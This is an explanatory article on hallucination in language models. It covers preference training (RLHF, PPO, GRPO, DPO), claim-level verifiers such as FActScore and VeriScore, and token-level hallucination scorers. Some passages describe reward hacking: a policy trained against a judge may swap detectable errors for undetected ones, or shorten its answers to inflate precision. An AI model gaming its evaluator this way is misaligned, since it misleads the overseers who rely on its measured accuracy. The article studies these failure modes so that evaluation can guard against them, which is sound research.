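# Fine-grained hallucination signals in preference training and the cost of auxiliary reward models

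## Hallucination and how models are trained on preferences

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. Developers reduce hallucinations partly through preference training, a late stage of training in which the model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. These judgements normally apply to whole answers, but errors tend to be local, such as a wrong name or date. Fine-grained hallucination signals are labels or scores for the specific words that are wrong. An auxiliary reward model can supply these signals during training. It is a second learned model that scores the first model's output and is not part of the finished product.

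Suppose that someone asks a model who was president of the United States in 2006, and the model answers:

> George W. Bush was president in 2006. He served two terms, from January 20, 2001, to January 20, 2008.

Bush left office in 2009. The rest is correct. The example adapts an answer from the open model Tülu 3 405B, quoted in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model's original answer gave the correct date.

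Language models write text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. A claim is the smallest piece of an answer that a reader can check as true or false on its own. The Bush answer makes four claims (he was president in 2006, served two terms, started on one date and finished on another), and only the last is false. A span is a run of consecutive tokens that receives one label. The span labeled wrong could be "2008", the full date, or the whole second sentence, but labeling the whole sentence would also mark two true claims as wrong.

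Real answers often mix correct and false claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart comparing models from 2024 and 2025, reports that GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response and that 12.9% of its claims were wrong, or roughly one false claim per answer. GPT-5 in its thinking mode made 7.2 correct claims per response with an error rate of 4.5%, or about one false claim in every three answers.

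### Errors against a document and errors against the world

We can only call "2008" wrong by comparing it with something. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) distinguish factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with what the user supplied or with the rest of the answer. Crediting Edison with the telephone is a factuality error. If a passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and a summary of it says a mountain range, the summary has a faithfulness error. The Bush answer, given from memory, is a factuality error. If the user had pasted in a biography with the misprint "2008", the same answer would be faithful to the biography but still factually wrong.

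An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give a model a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and ask where, according to the document, the Games took place. The answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the document. They also argue that factuality is a separate problem from hallucination. On their account, a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its input or its training data, so a model trained before the Paris Games that names Tokyo as the latest host is out of date but not hallucinating. Their practical reason for the distinction is that the remedies differ, since declining to answer prevents hallucination but adds no knowledge.

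Researchers still use "hallucination" in different senses. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes factuality errors, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the narrower sense. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) treats the competing definitions as one definition with different settings, chiefly the reference "world" against which the output is checked. This view is probably the most useful for training, because whoever labels errors has to pick a reference anyway. Labelers must find evidence before they can check a claim against the world, whereas a supplied document is already at hand.

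### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most accounts start from the version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

Training begins with a supervised stage. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to predict each answer token by token. For the question about Bush, a contractor would write a correct reply, and training would raise the probability of "2009" where the year belongs. The training signal therefore applies to individual tokens, but the model learns by imitating other people's text and gets no feedback on its own answers.

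Feedback enters at the comparison stage, when the model samples several answers to a prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, over about 33,000 prompts. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Helpfulness took priority over truthfulness and harmlessness when they conflicted during training, and this order was reversed only for the final evaluation. If the Bush answer were compared with one that reads only "George W. Bush," one labeller might prefer the longer answer because they missed the error in the date or thought it minor, while another might prefer the shorter one because of that error. The dataset would record which answer won but not the labeller's reason.

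The next step fits a reward model to these choices. This is usually a copy of the supervised model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, in which each item has a hidden strength and the chance that one item beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss is

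$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of comparisons $\mathcal{D}$. The reward model has adjustable parameters $\phi$ and gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability.

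If the winner scores 1.2 and the loser 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that the winner wins, and the loss for that pair is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17, and training would raise the winner's score relative to the loser's. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change it. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift their scores afterwards so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

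A reward model trained this way can learn to give answers with wrong dates lower scores, provided that labellers noticed such errors and that enough of the comparisons were decided by them. Even then, reward models predict labellers' choices only roughly. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, they correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by new labellers.

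### Reward minus a penalty for drift

In the last stage the model being trained, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. No human labels enter here. The policy's parameters $\theta$ change so as to maximise

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

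In this formula, only the prompts come from $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the answer is sampled from the policy. Such a sample is called a rollout. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the end of supervised training. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

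Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, so its scores become unreliable when the policy's outputs differ too much from that text. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and InstructGPT's training applied a KL penalty to each token. This penalty is fine-grained, but it doesn't measure truth. If the reference model favored "2008", a policy that has shifted to "2009" is penalized for the change, whichever year is correct.

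### PPO and its four models

To maximise the objective, Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that here uses four models. The policy generates a batch of rollouts. The reward model gives each finished answer one score, which PPO assigns to the final token. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The value model estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus the value model's estimate. Training updates only the policy and the value model.

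For each token $t$, PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that wrote the rollout. A positive advantage makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The clip function confines the ratio to a band of width $\varepsilon$, a small constant, on either side of 1. Once a token's probability has moved past the band in the desired direction, the gradient is zero and that token gets no further push from the batch.

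The value model is the one component of PPO that could in principle single out the date in the Bush answer. If it has learned that answers with wrong dates end in low scores, its estimate drops as soon as "2008" appears. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual way of computing advantages, uses such changes between one token and the next, so "2008" would get a lower advantage than its neighbours. But the value model must learn this from scores that arrive only at the end of an answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, points out that this may make it hard to train a value model that is accurate at each token. It also notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, which adds to the memory and computation needed for training.

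### GRPO: comparing answers to the same prompt

*DeepSeekMath* therefore drops the value model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments), scores each of them, and uses the group's average as the yardstick:

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, std is the standard deviation of the scores, and $A_{i,t}$ is the advantage of token $t$ in that answer. The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so every token of an answer gets the same advantage.

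If four rollouts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.32. If the Bush answer gets the 0.7 because it is fluent and full, its advantage is +0.63, and the update makes all its tokens more likely, including the incorrect "2008". If the reward model had detected the error and given the answer the 0.3 instead, every token would have received an advantage of −0.63, and the correct date of Bush's inauguration would have become less likely along with the wrong date of his departure.

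The rest of the algorithm resembles PPO. It uses the same clipped ratio but puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of in the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on prompts where the scores barely differ, and Lambert describes a variant that leaves the division out. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, omits the KL penalty and takes its rewards from a rule-based check instead of a learned reward model. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert presents RLHF as one of several training stages, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks taking up a growing share of the computation. A rule can check the answer to a mathematics problem against a key, but a paragraph about a president's career rarely comes with a key for each claim, so training for factual accuracy still tends to need a learned scorer or a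 model that looks things up.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a classification loss. It uses no separate reward model and no sampling in the training loop. DPO also compares whole answers, so where the Bush answer was rejected, the loss lowers the probability of its entire text relative to that of the preferred answer.

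### One score for many words

Training on whole answers seems to reduce hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had both supervised and preference training, so the comparison does not show how much the reward model contributed.

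A single score for the whole answer affects individual tokens only indirectly. "George W. Bush" appears in good and bad rollouts alike, so over many samples the increases and decreases in the probability of those tokens roughly cancel. If the reward model's score depends on dates at all, "2008" appears more often in low-scoring answers, and on balance its probability falls. This can work for a two-sentence reply, but rollouts of a longer answer differ in dozens of other ways, including tone, length, coverage and other facts, and all of these affect the same score.

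In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) argue that a single reward on the final token does not indicate which parts of a long text contain which errors, and that people find it hard to say reliably which of two answers is better when each has several different faults. PPO and GRPO can both use more detailed rewards. PPO accepts a reward at any token, and *DeepSeekMath* also tested a form of GRPO with a reward after each step of a solution, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that point onwards. Applying such a reward to the Bush answer would require a source that can distinguish the wrong "2008" from the correct words around it.

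## How hallucinations are counted

A reader can check the date in the Bush answer by looking it up, and most published hallucination figures come from an automated version of that check. In this pipeline, called a verifier, a language model splits an answer into claims, a search tool fetches evidence for each claim, a language model judges whether the evidence supports it, and a formula turns the verdicts into a rate. Researchers make different choices at every step, so the "hallucination rates" in two studies may measure different things.

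### FActScore: biographies against Wikipedia

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed the claim-by-claim approach by asking three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into claims, called "atomic facts", and other annotators checked these against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

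The score of an answer $y$ is its factual precision:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of facts in the answer, $\mathcal{C}$ is the knowledge source, and the bracket equals 1 when the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it does not refuse. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it was asked about became more obscure.

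The formula assumes that verdicts are indisputable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. The score is also relative to Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another 7 were unsupported by the page as a whole, often because Wikipedia did not mention them. Five were subjective, and 3 were annotator errors. Annotators could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the question, and the published scores count such facts as failures. Excluding them would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

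### SAFE and VeriScore: Google Search and checkable claims

SAFE, introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2024, replaces Wikipedia with Google Search to cover other topics. It extracts claims with a prompt adapted from FActScore, rewrites vague references such as "he", and drops claims it judges irrelevant. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE splits text too finely. From a passage about Napoleon's house on St Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place and that it is a Napoleonic museum, along with two versions of the claim that it is one of the best. Easy, true claims like these increase the number of supported claims and make errors a smaller share of the total. The relevance filter also removed some claims worth checking.

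Changing the source of evidence alters the counts too. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims but only 0.82 for unsupported ones. The number of unsupported claims thus seems to depend more on the source of evidence than the number of supported claims does.

VeriScore, the metric that Song and colleagues propose, also uses Google but checks only verifiable claims. They define such a claim as a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor skips advice, opinions and fiction. It reads each sentence alongside its neighbors so that it can replace pronouns with names. Each claim is used as a search query, and a model judges it against up to ten results. Short stories yielded 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence, while continuations of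 non-fiction books yielded 2.31. Raters who compared claims from VeriScore and SAFE preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster successor, based on VeriScore because VeriScore suits a wider range of topics.

The definition of a claim can change the score even when every claim is judged correctly. The Bush answer makes four claims if we split it finely, and one is false, so its precision is 75%. Under VeriScore's rule, the second sentence could count as one claim about two terms with their dates. The answer would then have two claims, one of them false, and a precision of 50%.

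### One answer on several scales

Suppose a longer answer makes 20 claims in 600 tokens. The evidence supports 15 of the claims, and the errors in the other five take up 18 tokens.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 15 / 20 claims | 75% |
| Hallucination rate, by claim | 5 / 20 claims | 25% |
| Token error rate | 18 / 600 tokens | 3% |
| Error-free or not | at least one false claim | fails |

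A method that cut the token error rate from 3% to 2% might have made the same improvement as one that raised precision from 75% to 83%, but no fixed formula converts one measure to the other. Each false claim in this answer contains 3.6 wrong tokens on average, about the length of a name or a date. If annotators marked whole sentences of 25 tokens instead, the same five false claims would give a token error rate of 21%.

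Whether an answer passes the error-free test depends heavily on its length. If every claim had an independent 99% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims would pass 95% of the time and one with 20 claims 82% of the time. This is only a rough guide because real errors tend to cluster, but published figures show a similar gap between error rates for claims and for whole responses. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. In the same comparison, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect. An earlier OpenAI chart for production traffic with browsing showed a rate of 4.5% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode, so one company's figures for one model can differ by a factor of four when the test changes.

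The strict test may stop distinguishing between models on hard material. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) counts an answer as grounded only if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory. Small open models that wrote biographies from memory scored close to zero on this test, both before and after training. FActScore could still have distinguished a biography with two errors from one with twenty.

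*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination rate" in two senses. For long answers, it is the share of claims that are incorrect, or one minus factual precision. For short questions, it is the share of answers that are incorrect, and "I don't know" does not count as incorrect. The paper also reports two different rates for long answers before training, 76.2% in the introduction and 61.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model in the results section.

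### Why precision alone favors short answers

Precision is the number of correct claims divided by the total number of claims, so leaving out a doubtful claim raises it. If a model cut the 20-claim answer to its three safest claims, precision would rise from 75% to 100%, but the reader would lose 12 correct claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that stating one correct fact is far easier than stating fifty without a mistake. Min and colleagues also found that facts later in a biography were less accurate, so a model could improve its score by stopping early. Refusing difficult prompts would also help. This matters more in training than in evaluation, because rewarding a policy for precision encourages it to write less.

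One remedy is to report the detail level, meaning the number of supported claims per answer. In tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar FActScores, but GPT-4 produced 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT produced 37. Length is a poor substitute for this count, because false claims make an answer longer too.

Another is to combine precision with a target number of claims. VeriScore takes a measure called F1@K from SAFE:

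$$P = \frac{S}{N},\qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$N$ is the number of claims in the answer, $S$ is the number of supported claims, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for 100% recall. The score is zero if no claim is supported. With $K=20$, the long answer above has a precision and a recall of 75%, so its F1 is also 75%. The three-claim version has a precision of 100% but a recall of 15%, so its F1 is 26%.

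F1@K introduces a new arbitrary choice, the value of $K$. At $K=32$, the value Song and colleagues used for one set of prompts, the long answer's score falls from 75% to 58% without any change in its text. They set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, and *FactAlign* uses a fixed 100. Since the median depends on which models are compared, adding models that make more claims can lower the other models' scores.

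It also favors long answers, even when a short one would do. Two versions of GPT-3.5 differed by an average of 12.5 points in VeriScore's tests, and Song and colleagues attributed the gap to the lower scorer's shorter responses, which averaged about 9 sentences compared with 16. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adjusts for length to address a similar bias on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. On the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

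None of these measures depends on whether the facts are relevant, so a model that recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question would score high on precision and detail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore also report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a language model judges the new answer better than one from the model before training. A win rate near 50% means that the judge favors neither model overall. But a win rate, like the whole-answer reward described earlier, does not identify what is missing from an answer.

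Informativeness scores are more specific. Wang and colleagues give every question a checklist of required and optional points. An answer scores up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, once it has covered them all, up to 0.2 more for the optional ones. The checklist revealed a loss of coverage that a measure of errors alone would have missed. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward only for error-free answers, the error-free share rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but the model's average number of claims fell from 16.0 to 11.7 and its coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 0.546, but only 9.7% of the answers were error-free.

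### Scoring marked words

Fine-grained training needs the location of the wrong words, which a claim-level verdict does not give. Some benchmarks therefore contain answers in which people have marked the errors. RAGTruth, which Niu and colleagues released at the end of 2023, is a common one. It contains nearly 18,000 answers that language models wrote from supplied material when answering questions, summarizing, or converting structured data into text. Annotators marked the spans that contradicted the material or had no basis in it. RAGTruth therefore tests for faithfulness errors, and a scorer that does well on it may still miss false statements that a model makes from memory.

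Let $W$ be the set of tokens that people marked as wrong and $M$ the set that the scorer marked. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M\cap W|}{|M|},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M\cap W|}{|W|}$$

and F1 combines the two as before. Precision here describes the scorer's marks, so it has nothing to do with the factual precision of the answer.

Suppose a scorer marks 24 tokens of the 600-token answer, and 12 of them are among the 18 wrong ones. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57%. It has wrongly marked 12 tokens and missed 6, so it has classified 582 of the 600 correctly, an accuracy of 97%. Accuracy is a useless measure here because a scorer that marked nothing would also be 97% accurate, despite a recall of zero.

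Span scores also depend on the rule for partial matches. If annotators marked only "2008" in the Bush answer and the scorer marked "January 20, 2008", an exact-match rule would count a miss and an any-overlap rule would count a hit. RAGTruth's evaluation measures overlap in characters. Four of the scorer's 16 characters match, so precision is 25%, recall is 100% and F1 is 40%. Researchers must also decide whether to pool answers before computing F1 or average over them, and how to score answers without errors, for which recall is undefined. Span F1 scores are comparable only if all these conventions match.

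### How often the judges are right

Agreement between human annotators sets a rough ceiling on how reliably hallucinations can be counted. In Min and colleagues' study, two annotators labeling the same facts agreed on 96% of those from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge the same 50 claims using the same search results, and all three agreed on 82% of them.

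Automatic judges need evidence to come close to human scores. When Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge InstructGPT's facts without retrieved passages, it estimated a FActScore of 82.1%, compared with 42.5% from human annotators. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%. For each of the three systems tested, at least one automatic method came within two points of the human score, but the best method differed between systems. A small LLaMA model combined with a second, retrieval-based test was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI.

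A judge can also produce an accurate total from inaccurate individual verdicts, because the false claims it accepts offset the true claims it rejects. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than the LLaMA method, but its totals were often further off because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting unsupported facts. The method with the more accurate total may be good enough for ranking models. It is less suitable for training than its total suggests, because each wrong verdict rewards or penalizes a particular claim, and a mistake on another claim does not correct the signal for those tokens.

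The category "unsupported" is a bigger problem than the judge's mistakes. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results, and they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts the last two groups together as unsupported, so most of the claims it counts against a model are merely inconclusive. One such claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search results did not address this directly, and the researchers could not settle it after a long search. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to avoid obscure claims as well as false ones, which may suit a cautious assistant but is different from learning to be accurate.

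These human checks date from 2023 and 2024. *Only Say What You Know* already runs VeriScore with GPT-5, which probably judges evidence better than the models that Song and colleagues tested, but it still cannot use pages that the search did not return. Using fixed answer keys instead is also risky. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA, a popular question set, contains incorrect reference answers and has leaked into models' training data.

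### When the same verifier trains and tests

If the judge misses one of the five false claims in the long answer, the measured precision is 80% instead of the true 75%. Training against this judge can raise the measured precision either by reducing the policy's errors or by replacing errors that the judge catches with errors that it misses. If the judge came to miss four of the five, the measured precision would rise to 95% while the true precision stayed at 75%. A final test with the same judge would show a gain of 15 points, and readers could not tell from the result that the gain was spurious.

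Researchers have separated the training scorer from the evaluation scorer to different degrees. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues train with a fast reimplementation of VeriScore and evaluate with the original. They describe this as partial evidence against overfitting, which seems fair. Both versions handle claims and search the same way, so any error in that procedure would also affect the evaluation.

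*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* goes further in separating the training check from the evaluation. During training, the open model Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with cached web pages and looks for contradictions. For the evaluation, GPT-4.1 extracts the claims and a smaller version of it checks whether other documents support them. A claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts therefore passes in training but counts as a hallucination in the evaluation. The annotators' verdicts for VeriScore suggest that such claims could be far more common than contradicted ones. An improvement that holds up under this different check is more convincing than one measured with the training judge.

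Wang and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and the open model GPT-OSS, which reduces the influence of either judge's quirks. But both models also helped write the checklists, so the coverage scores are less independent than the grounding scores.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's current test, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* of September 2026, uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, with identifying details removed. OpenAI reports the share of new responses that contain any error (the response-level hallucination rate) and the share that repeat the flagged error. It warns that both rates should be much higher than in ordinary use because these conversations are especially prone to hallucination. OpenAI plots the rates in a chart and writes that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6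 Sol, especially at settings for very fast answers with little reasoning.

The test may favor new models because its conversations were chosen for containing an older model's mistakes. An equally good model that makes different mistakes would score better. If some of the flagged answers came from Sol, the comparison favors Astra. Fortune (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the card gives hardly any detail about this test, not even the number of items. OpenAI kept the test in two October reports, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

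Other results are reported only as relative improvements. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in OpenAI's internal tests on prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which Wang and colleagues also use, scores whole answers too. The model must answer from a supplied document, and its answer passes only if it addresses the request and the document supports everything the answer says. The first condition stops a model from passing with a short reply that avoids the question.

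In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counts wrong answers separately from abstentions on questions the model had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, which left its net accuracy slightly lower. Whether it hallucinates more than Mythos 5 depends on how one weighs wrong answers against abstentions.

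When models can abstain, the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on a multilingual test of factual knowledge as 12.1% incorrect and 55.2% unsure. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, the model was wrong on 12% of all questions but 27% of those it tried to answer. In its AA-Omniscience test, the research firm Artificial Analysis instead divides by the number of questions a model did not answer correctly, which would make the rate 18%. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in AA-Omniscience for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination. It answered more questions correctly than any other model tested, but on the rest it was more likely than many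 of them to give a wrong answer rather than abstain.

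## Training a scorer to mark the wrong words

A verifier runs a search and calls a large model at least once for every claim, which is slow when reinforcement learning produces thousands of rollouts. A scorer is a learned model that reads an answer once and gives each token or span a hallucination score. If training uses those scores to reward the policy, the scorer is a reward model.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

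At every token, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which encodes the token and its context. The output layer converts the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. To make a scorer, developers replace that layer as they would for an ordinary reward model, except that the new layer returns a score at every token:

$$s_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

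Here $h_i$ is the hidden state at token $i$, $w$ and $b$ are new parameters, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s_i$ is the estimated probability that the token is wrong. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built such a scorer for image descriptions from a model with 3 billion parameters. Each hidden state has 2,048 numbers, so the new layer has only 2,049 parameters. The layers underneath need training too. When they left the language layers unchanged, the scorer's accuracy at judging whole answers fell from 83% to 53%, close to guessing.

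The scorer learns from answers in which someone has labeled the tokens. Its loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{answer}}\big[a_i\log s_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-s_i)\big]$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the label marks token $i$ as wrong and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of labeled tokens. If the scorer gives the incorrect "2008" in the Bush answer a score of 0.1, that token's loss is 2.30. At a score of 0.7 the loss is 0.36. The sum leaves out the question and any source documents, a step called masking. The scorer still takes them as input, but they have no labels to predict.

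*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) follows this recipe with little added. It starts from ModernBERT, an encoder, meaning a language model that reads text in both directions and does not write any. The input is the source documents, the question and the answer, joined into one sequence, and the labels are the errors that humans marked in RAGTruth. After training, LettuceDetect merges neighboring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span. The larger of its two scorers has 396 million parameters, and a single GPU can process 30 to 60 examples per second.

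This small trained scorer reached an F1 of 79.2% at deciding whether an answer contained any hallucination, but only 58.9% at locating the text that people had marked. GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger general model from 2024, did worse when prompted to do the same tasks, scoring 63.4% and 28.3%. The trained scorer still missed 46% of the marked text.

A scorer without source documents must rely on facts stored in its own parameters, and a small scorer may not have stored the date Bush left office. A probe, a small classifier that reads an existing model's activations, removes the need for a second language model.

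### Labels for tokens, spans and sentences

The choice of which token to mark as wrong can be arbitrary, so token labels can be less precise than they look. In one RAGTruth answer, the third quartile splits off the "highest 75%" of the data, where the source has "lowest 75% or highest 25%". Changing either "highest" to "lowest" or "75%" to "25%" would correct the answer, so neither token is the wrong one by itself, and the annotators marked both.

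Token scores can also jump up and down within a phrase, whereas people mark unbroken runs of words. *CORTEX* (2026) therefore smooths its scores after computing them, so that neighboring tokens tend to get the same label.

Another option is to give each span one label, at its last token, which suits models that process text from left to right. In "January 20, 2008", such a model's hidden state at "January" contains nothing about the year, so a label there would train the scorer to guess. At the end of the span, the hidden state can reflect the whole date. The drawback is that something has to divide the answer into spans before the scorer can run.

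Software can easily find sentence boundaries, but labels on whole sentences also cover many correct words. Fu and colleagues show an image description in which 15 of 208 tokens (7%) are wrong, and those tokens are spread across 6 of its 10 sentences.

Annotators agree more on larger units of text. In *RAGTruth* (2024), two annotators gave consistent labels for 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans. Even sentence labels can be hard to get right when the source is long. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labeled sentences against long documents. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed, their label was right 89% of the time.

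### Human labels: Fine-Grained RLHF

Fine-Grained RLHF, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual starting point for work on training with localized human feedback. They first trained T5-large, an older language model, on 1,000 human answers to ambiguous factual questions, with relevant Wikipedia passages supplied. The model then answered the remaining questions, and 15 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test marked its errors. Wu and colleagues trained the reward models on 2,835 of these annotated answers.

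Workers looked for three types of error:

- text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent
- facts that the passages contradicted or did not support
- information that the answer should have included but did not

Annotators marked the exact words for the first two error types and the relevant passage sentences for the third. They did not check whether spans they had marked as irrelevant were true, so Wu and colleagues left sentences with only a relevance error out of the factuality scorer's loss.

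Marking an example took about six minutes and cost $1.65 on average, or about $4,700 for the training set. The same workers also compared whole answers to provide data for an ordinary preference model. This took as long and cost as much per question, and Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained feedback is no more expensive. But workers compared four answers per question and marked only one, so marking cost more per answer. Both tasks were cheaper than having people write answers, which took about 15 minutes each.

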